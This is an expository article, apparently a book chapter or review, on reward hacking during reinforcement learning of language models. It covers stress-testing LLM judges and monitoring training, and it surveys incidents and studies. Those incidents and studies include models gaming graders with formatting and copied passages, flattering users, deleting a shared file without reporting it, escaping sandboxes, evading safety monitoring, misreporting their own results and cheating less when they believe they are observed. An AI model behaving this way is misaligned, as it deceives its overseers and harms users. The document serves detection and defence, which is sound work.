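A developer can estimate exposure by sampling about 4,000 answers from the starting policy. No trick with an exposure below 1.9 took off in the 36 runs, so a value near or above that is a good reason to stop and fix the judge. A lower value doesn't rule out a problem, because tricks typically took off after earning a few hundred false rewards, and a longer run gives a rarer trick time to earn as many. In some later runs, a trick with an exposure of about one replaced the first trick after the first had spread. Policies without the special fine-tuning didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps, but Zhao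 and colleagues saw a collapse without any planted examples.

### Change the form, then the substance

Testing a judge with empty answers exposes only crude errors. A judge may reject an answer that is just a colon and still make the common mistake of preferring a poor answer with headings to a good one without them. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared five judge models and found that style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Bias from the order in which a judge saw two answers never exceeded 0.04.

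The Evaluator Stress Test, from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, compares two kinds of edit to the same answer. Edits to the form turn paragraphs into bullets or remove headings, while keeping the meaning and roughly the length. Edits to the content rewrite the text or extract its main points and leave the layout alone. If $s$ is the judge's score for the original, and $\bar{s}_{\text{form}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{content}}$ are the average scores after five edits of each kind, the test calculates

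$$\Delta_{\text{form}} = s - \bar{s}_{\text{form}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{content}} = s - \bar{s}_{\text{content}}, \qquad G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}.$$

Suppose an answer about ibuprofen scores 8. It scores 6 without its headings and bullets, and 7.5 with its content edited. The differences are 2 and 0.5, so $G$ is 0.8. Akter and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.6 worked best, so the test would flag this answer's score as due to its form.

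The ratio $G$ can exceed its intended range of 0 to 1 when an edit raises the score. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples of gaming, the differences were 0.31 and −0.12, which gives 1.63. Comparing the two differences directly avoids this problem.

A more serious limitation is that the content edits also had to preserve the meaning, so they show how much wording affects the judge's score but not whether a wrong answer lowers it. To test a judge before training, a developer should make the second edit harmful, for example by deleting or reversing the warning about blood pressure. If adding headings raises the score by as much as reversing the warning lowers it, training shouldn't start.

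Akter and colleagues designed their test mainly for use during training, where they combined it with two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and the other looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled cases, about 17% of which involved gaming, the combination had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. At those rates, in 1,000 outputs the detectors would catch 134 of the 171 gamed ones, miss the other 37, and raise about 47 false alarms.

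One flagged answer is weak evidence, but a rising share of flagged answers is worth acting on. In a run that trained a policy on GPT-4's judgements, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The correlation detector gave a warning at the fourth checkpoint. Across all conditions, the warning typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

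### Run a short trial

The next step is a short run with the intended judge, training algorithm and reward, to see what the policy learns to write.

Hard prompts are the best choice for this trial. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of experiments that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never did so on the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even when a trick was earning nine false rewards per step. Under GRPO, an accepted trick received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

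A trial can also show what kind of hack to expect. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built tasks on which a program could compute the true reward exactly. They then weakened this check in seven ways and trained policies against the weakened versions. They could predict the kind of hack from an audit of the weakened check and a short pilot that measured how often its reward reached the maximum. With one overgenerous check, the policy learned to pad its answers. The measured reward ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

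After the trial, someone should read the highest-scoring answers next to the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. If the highest-scoring answers increasingly share an opening, a layout or a stock phrase but are otherwise no better, the judge has failed. Passing the trial is weaker evidence than failing it, because a policy may not find a trick until hundreds of steps later.

### Compare the judge with an independent check

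Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a project to train models to admit when a question has no answer. The project included 16 runs, one for each combination of four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a separate test whose questions never appeared in training.

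The judged scores stayed flat for about 400 steps. The SimpleQA score then rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps, and the HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed this pattern. Su suspected the judge, because small models don't suddenly learn obscure facts they haven't been taught.

A simple program settled the matter by searching each response for the reference answer or its significant words. Su applied it to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

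| Model | Judged correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The judge had passed 47 of the 150 responses (31%), but about 40 of those 47 did not contain the reference answer. Training had not added to the model's knowledge. The 31% pass rate is far below the training curve's peak of 95%, and Su doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are far above the share of responses that contained the right answer.

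Word matching misses correct answers phrased differently and accepts responses that mention the right name but choose another. But those errors affected the untrained model too, so they can't explain why the two measures diverged. Random variation in the judge can't explain it either, because when Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, at least 95% got the same grade every time.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. Su then asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other models' responses without changing the answers, and their judged scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. When responses from the model that had hacked the judge were reformatted the same way, they lost 4 points on HotpotQA but gained 10 on SimpleQA, so formatting could still raise that model's score. GPT-4o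 may also have corrected some answers while reformatting them, which could be checked by repeating the word match on the reformatted responses.

Su replaced the long grading instructions with five lines, had the judge check only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and saw no more hacking in many later runs. This is only weak evidence that the new judge is harder to hack, because the original was hacked in just one run out of 16.

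SimpleQA's questions were held out from training, but the test gave no protection because the same judge marked the answers. A developer should run a check like Su's word match at every checkpoint. If the judged score rises clearly while the independent score stays flat or falls, training should stop until someone has read the answers. A set of 150 questions is enough to catch a jump like Su's. But at 50% accuracy, its standard error is about four percentage points, so it would miss a slow decline of one or two points.

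If a task has no reference answers, developers can add related questions that have them, or pay an expert to read a sample of answers each time they test the judge. If the judge grades with rubrics, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap offer further evidence.

An overall score can also hide serious damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or decline when unsure. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy learned to refuse 98% of new questions of that kind, yet its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. The independent check should report results for each kind of question, and a collapse in any of them is a reason to stop.

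### Look for copied answers and missing scores

Some judges check only whether the documents given to the policy support its answer. A policy can satisfy such a judge by copying from those documents. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied this in systems that retrieve passages and then answer a question from them. The policies trained on simple measures of word overlap that stood in for the judges' criteria, rather than on the judges themselves, but they still learned to game these measures. Many copied a passage instead of answering, and a judge without a reference answer would rate such a copy as highly faithful to the source.

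Nagori used the known answers in PubMedQA as the independent check. If only answers that a policy stated itself are counted, the original models had an average accuracy of 0.51, and policies trained with the system's standard method averaged 0.21. Copying did the most harm when it replaced the answer. If a policy gave its answer before copying a passage, the answer usually remained intact but was followed by a lot of useless text. Policies that merely repeated the question lost no accuracy. A developer who detects a strange behavior should therefore measure how much harm it does before deciding how urgently to act.

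The judge's average score hid part of the problem because it excluded answers that received no score. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic measure, returned no score for 28–41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original models' answers to the same questions. Suppose the measure scores 65 of 100 answers, with an average of 0.95. If the other 35 deserved 0.2, the true average would be 0.69. Counting every missing score as zero gives a lower limit of 0.62. A developer should report the share of answers that received a score next to every average, and stop to investigate if that share drops during training.

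Nagori also tested a common remedy, penalizing bad formatting, in matched runs with six random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with a cleaning step alone and 0.99 with the penalty. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found a similar problem with a penalty for copying. Training for faithfulness without the penalty had reduced exact matches with the known answers from 45.5% to 27.6%. With the penalty, the policy copied much less but wrote more empty sentences, and exact matches fell to 20.2%. After any change to the reward, a developer should repeat the earlier tests and look for new exploits as well as the old one.

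### Practise on a judge with known faults

In a normal run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came early or late. Wang and colleagues, whose rubric experiments used biases planted in the judge, built a testbed called CHERRL to solve this. One judge scores the answer normally. A second looks only for a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer within the answer itself. The policy's reward is

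$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. Because the testbed records both parts, a researcher can see the normal score stall or fall while the total rises. Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

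In one experiment, researchers tested four planted biases, one at a time, on each of two sets of tasks. The policy, Qwen3-4B, hacked the judge in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. A trial of 100 steps would have caught only two of the six.

Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature rewarded by the planted bias was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because ordinary training then makes the feature more frequent. On the instruction-following tasks, hacking of the bias toward self-praise began last, at step 478, but did the most damage. The resulting policy scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without a planted bias. It scored slightly higher than that policy (10.5 against 8.5) on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers.

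Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads training logs. It gets each rollout's step, prompt, answer and score, but not the separate normal score, which a developer wouldn't have in a real run. It can search the logs and run calculations, and it must name the step at which hacking began and give evidence. Because the researchers know when hacking actually began, they can measure how far off the detector's answer is.

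A planted bias is easier to study than a natural one because it adds a fixed bonus for one clear feature. The unbiased judge is also an ordinary language model with its own faults. A developer can still use such a testbed to check a detector before relying on it. A detector that misses a planted bias isn't ready for a real run. Even a good detector may miss the same faults as the training judge, so the independent check is still needed when the detector finds nothing.

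### Retrain the judge on its mistakes

A developer can retrain the judge on the bad answers it passed in these tests. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for empty openings. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary examples of judged answers.

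The resulting judge passed 0.1% of empty answers on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone passed 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from those. The fragments helped more with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as before (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91), so it wasn't resisting empty answers by rejecting everything. None of the ten test answers appeared in the new training data, which suggests the judge had learned something general about empty openings. These results don't show whether it would also resist invented rules, flattering headings or copied passages.

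In experiments by Akter and colleagues, hardened judges reduced gaming from 19.2% to 12.4%, so almost two thirds of it remained. Further training of a judge can also create new weaknesses. The more accurate judge in Lyu and colleagues' comparison passed a lone curly bracket on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from did so on 13%.

When a developer fixes one weakness in a judge, the policy may start exploiting another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the tricks, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy exploited a different trick in all four runs, and in three of them it was the one predicted by the exposure calculated beforehand. These policies had learned all 14 tricks in advance, so an ordinary policy might take longer to find another. A developer who retrains a judge should still test it on kinds of bad answer that were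 left out of the retraining, recalculate the exposures, and repeat the trial before using the judge to set the reward.

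## What models learn when cheating is rewarded

If every test misses an exploit, the policy keeps earning reward for it until training ends, and the developer may release a model that has practised cheating. The model may have learned only one trick, such as opening its answers with a stock phrase, which would mostly waste training and do little harm outside it. Or it may have learned to work out what its grader checks and supply that, a habit it could apply to any task and that could make it unsafe.

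### Faulty rewards in commercial training

Most experiments so far used small models, and many used flaws that researchers had planted. Two leading developers have described similar failures in their own products.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its ChatGPT model GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted rewards at once. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

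Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a rash plan to quit a job. A candid answer scores 7 on the main reward and 4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the candid answer gets 6.4 and the flattering one 6.6, so training reinforces flattery even though the main reward ranks the two answers correctly.

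OpenAI's tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was not an independent check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because of the user results, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, gave ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, so even a fault lasting a few days can reach many people.

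User ratings may not be the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

Anthropic's problems arose in training environments, each of which consists of a task, the tools the policy can use, and the check that scores its work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, after the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The model had also learned to add many disclaimers and caveats, which raised a reward meant to encourage honesty.

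The model learned to write notes in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, but it also wrote them on tasks whose prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned either habit and changed the environments.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A policy could exploit only some of the flagged environments, but some faulty ones also escaped detection. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is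 doing.

These figures come from one company at one time, so they don't establish how common faulty environments are elsewhere. The company trained on faulty rewards even though it had automated monitoring and a strong interest in the problem.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary to get a task done. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that was asked to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

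The table combines results from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
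| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models clearly cheat less than most rivals on this test, but the evidence that they cheat less than their predecessors is weaker. Opus 5.5 does better than Opus 5, though its confidence interval is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. The tests behind this result and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% used different tasks and definitions, so comparing the two doesn't show that OpenAI solved the problem in five months.

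An older test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models exploited shortcuts at rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. It also compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and the one trained with more reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts substantially more often.

A small change in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed.

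Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' submissions. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Nobody retrained these agents, so the effect came from what they had read earlier in the experiment. The result shows how readily current models treat one successful cheat as a guide to the next task, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a model's weights.

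### From coding shortcuts to other harms

To find out what rewarded cheating does to a model's weights, researchers have to train a model that cheats and test it on other tasks. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either by fine-tuning it on documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

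Teaching the models the cheats first made them likely to try cheating, and the environments then rewarded the cheats that worked. Models that learned to exploit the coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour in areas where training never directly rewarded it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried the same approach outside Anthropic's production system. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports some emergent misalignment there too. They also published code and model checkpoints that let others examine the effect, which matters because few outsiders can inspect a company's training environments.

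Højmark and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut in a coding exercise affects a model's other behavior because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from completing the task. Another possible explanation is that the model has read much human writing in which people who cheat also do other bad things, so training that makes it act like a cheater also makes it behave badly in other ways. Under the first explanation, the model should do harm when it expects harm to score well, whereas under the second it might do harm even without a reward.

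A second Anthropic experiment fits the first explanation better. In work Anthropic described in August 2026, researchers deliberately trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that could be hacked. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a policy hacking it in an earlier training run, or reviewers had found a weakness that would allow hacking.

The researchers then placed the model in simulated situations, some based on recent security incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. In most of these cases, the model did harm to get a higher score, as one would expect if it had learned to value high scores.

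Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is particularly useful because the two differ mainly in the extra training. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tests show what the model would attempt but not what it could have achieved against real defences.

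### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Neither experiment directly measures whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues at the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to measure this. They use "grader" to mean whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model, a test or a monitor.

The obvious method is to write a prompt in which the grader and the user want different things, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 such a prompt, it treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

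Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they wrote large numbers of false documents, styled as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, that took some invented fact for granted. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

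Suppose the documents describe graders as rewarding list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to get a higher score from the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or reading so much about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them.

To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the same model:

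1. The first copy reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and that the developer prefers loops.
2. The second copy reads the reverse, that the grader prefers loops and the developer prefers comprehensions.
3. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, whose prompts don't mention these preferences.
4. The researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions and subtract the second rate from the first.

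Both copies read about both styles, so a general increase in attention to comprehensions should largely cancel out. If $f$ is the feature being counted, $\neg f$ its opposite, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the result is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that sided with its developer. The method can also replace either party with the user or with an invented European regulation, which serves as a control.

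Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints saved during a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They measured three features of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone. The strength of the trend varied between tasks.

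Few people care whether a model uses a loop, so the next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

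| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint did, so a developer who used an honesty test with an obvious purpose could easily mistake it for an improvement. But before it read any of the false documents, its rate of broken promises was close to 87%, so it already behaved much like the copy that believed completion earned reward. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified official reports, gave a similar result.

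The model's written reasoning would not have revealed every case. In separate tests, two o3 checkpoints discussed their graders in 30–32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of runs they took such an action without discussing the grader.

To connect reward-seeking with cheating, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another safety group, Redwood Research, had trained to hack rewards. The average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b on list comprehensions rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less strongly.

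A further check partly supports the method. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On broader coding tasks, the version trained to please users often showed almost no preference between the user and the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, so the extra training may only have cancelled that preference. A comparison between checkpoints of one model is therefore easier to trust than a single gap taken as an absolute measure.

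### Why a general habit can displace narrow tricks

A general habit such as reward-seeking may start out much rarer than a simple trick. It can still end up more common, because training rewards it in many environments, while most tricks work in only a few.

A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training tasks favour reward-seeking, and that enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking.

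A small calculation, separate from that model, shows how variety can have this effect. Suppose there are $N$ environments, and the policy normally fails in all of them. In each one, a trick that works only there appears in a share $s$ of rollouts and earns full reward. Reasoning about the grader appears in a share $g$ of rollouts everywhere and also earns full reward. If a success with grader reasoning in one environment makes it more likely in all of them, the early growth of the two habits is roughly

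$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s^2, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = N g^2,$$

where one unit of time $t$ covers every environment once, with the learning rate set to 1 for simplicity. A trick gets reinforced only in its own environment, while grader reasoning gets reinforced in all $N$. Starting from $s_0$ and $g_0$, the trick takes off after about $1/s_0$ units of time and grader reasoning after about $1/(N g_0)$. Grader reasoning takes off first if

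$$g_0 > \frac{s_0}{N}.$$

If each trick initially appears in 1% of rollouts and grader reasoning in 0.01%, the two become common at the same time when there are 100 environments. With 1,000 environments, grader reasoning becomes common ten times sooner than the tricks do. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* found a roughly straight line in its own model.

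The calculation leaves out the habit developers want, which is trying to do the task properly. Like reward-seeking, that habit is general, and it starts out far more common. In an environment with a sound check, honest work gets as much reward as reward-seeking, so training favours neither. Training pushes the policy towards reward-seeking only in environments where cheating gets more reward. The faulty tenth of Anthropic's environments is therefore more worrying than the figure alone might suggest, because training in the sound environments would not necessarily undo the effect of the faulty ones.

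It is also why reward-seeking may be hard to remove once a model has learned it. If a developer finds a cheat and penalises it, the model can learn that graders now punish that cheat and still seek reward in general. Højmark and colleagues make this argument, but they have not measured how often models respond this way.

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that success in one environment strengthens grader reasoning everywhere. If real models learn separate versions of the habit for maths, coding and conversation, training in varied environments will strengthen it much less. Mythos Preview's notes to an absent reviewer suggest that at least some habits spread between environments, but they don't show how far.

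### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Researchers deliberately produced the most alarming models in these experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model how to cheat before training it, and Anthropic later chose 80 environments because they were faulty. An ordinary training run has far more sound environments than faulty ones, and developers try to remove the faults. These experiments can show that rewarding cheating causes wider misbehaviour, but they probably overstate how much an ordinary run would cause.

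The o3 results partly answer this objection, because OpenAI ran that training to improve the model's abilities, not to make it cheat. But Højmark and colleagues had no matching run with flawless rewards, so they can't say how much of the growth in the grader gap came from rewarded cheating. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to attend to its grader even when the grader is right. Comparing gpt-oss-120b before and after training to hack gives better evidence about the effect of rewarded cheating, but that model was trained to hack deliberately. Neither experiment shows that accidental cheating in an ordinary run causes a large rise in reward-seeking, though together they make it plausible.

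A second difficulty is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Released models normally have a good deal of it, and it seems to help. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour substantially reduced both reward hacking and reward-seeking. Inoculation prompting, which changes how the training prompt describes cheating, can also limit how much learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour.

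Safety training hasn't removed the problem, however. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and still had a grader gap of 33 points on one coding feature. GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model when METR caught it cheating so often. But a preference for the grader's coding style is very different from sabotage, and a released model might follow its grader on list comprehensions but not on whether to break a promise. Testing this would require repeating the honesty test on finished models.

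Models may seek reward only in situations that look like training. Højmark and colleagues accept this possibility and define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might reason about graders when working on code with automatic tests and behave quite differently when comforting a bereaved person.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this narrower view. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on their safety tests, describes internal signals that track whether the model thinks a grader is scoring it. These signals were weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. When researchers suppressed them, this mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders tend to reward, and the researchers saw no serious rise in misbehaviour. If the models had been behaving well only for a grader's benefit,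 suppressing the signals should have made them behave worse.

But a model that cheats only on tests can still do damage outside them. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

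Ordinary work can also look much like a test. A programmer who asks an agent to make failing tests pass is giving it almost the same task as a coding environment does. Visible tests and a promise that passing work would be accepted led a third of Vaid's agents to cheat, and both conditions are common in software development.

Anthropic's own models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests in 2026. The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed, but it also points to the tests, in which the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic credits its checks on training environments as a major reason why its released models behave better than the deliberately trained one. That is reasonable, but the company has not shown how a production model would have turned out without those checks.

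### Does less cheating mean less reward-seeking?

A developer can lower a model's cheating rate by making the model more honest, or by teaching it when cheating is likely to be caught. Gray Swan's figures can't distinguish the two, because a reward-seeking model that believed it was taking a safety test would also have a strong reason not to cheat.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that gives some cause for concern. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task built to offer an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one sentence to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measured agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only reduced the rate from 57% to 53%.

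Fable 5.2 seems to behave differently when it expects someone to examine its behaviour. The added sentence didn't forbid cheating or explain the task any better, so it probably wouldn't have prevented so many of the shortcuts if they had been honest misunderstandings. The model may also have read the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted. Even without the sentence, the newer model cheated much less than the old one, so some of the improvement may be real.

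This is thin evidence. It comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice, who calls it tentative, has withdrawn an earlier title that described the model as paranoid. The result also relies on a statement in the prompt, the kind of test that Højmark and colleagues consider unreliable.

The same post shows that a low cheating rate can easily mislead. On a benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both models the same rate, 4.1%. At first, peralice thought even 10% was too high, because the model's descriptions of its work made the flagged runs look like grader mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did.

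Asking models whether they tried to cheat is also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the task allowed, since they often acknowledged the action but said it was permitted.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a finding by the researcher Thaman that models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. Many of these rationales presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a monitor that looked only for admissions of guilt would miss them. The other 28% of episodes contained no explicit rationale.

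A better test would measure the cheating rate and the grader gap on the same series of models. If both fell from one version to the next, the developer would have good reason to think that the newer model's behavior depended less on what its grader rewards. If cheating fell while the gap stayed the same or grew, the model would more likely have learned what graders now punish. Højmark and colleagues' method requires fine-tuning two copies of each model, so developers of the most capable closed models would have to run the test themselves or allow outsiders to run it.

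## Repairing a reward that is being hacked

A developer who catches a policy hacking its reward during training should first try to repair the source of the false reward. The other remedies are for faults that nobody can find or fix in time.

### Fix the task or the judge

Closing a loophole removes the reward for exploiting it, so the policy has no exploit to conceal. Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026 and put the flagged ones back only after their owners had fixed them and they had passed a rebuilt review. It also wrote a specification that every reward and environment must now follow. After the security incidents that summer, it paused its riskier environments for several weeks, and some stayed paused until someone could check them by hand.

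Anthropic found that tasks nobody can solve honestly, and tasks that are easy to cheat on, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. Developers can catch many of the unsolvable tasks by running a known correct solution to each task through the scoring code and removing the task if that solution fails.

Repairing the reward doesn't undo what the policy has already learned, and further training may not remove a reward-seeking habit. That is a good reason to return to a checkpoint from before the hacking began, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, losing three days of training.

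There is some evidence that better environments produce better models. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models, and it suspects that updated training environments are the cause. But other things also changed between those models. Anthropic's audits before release had also not revealed misalignment this severe.

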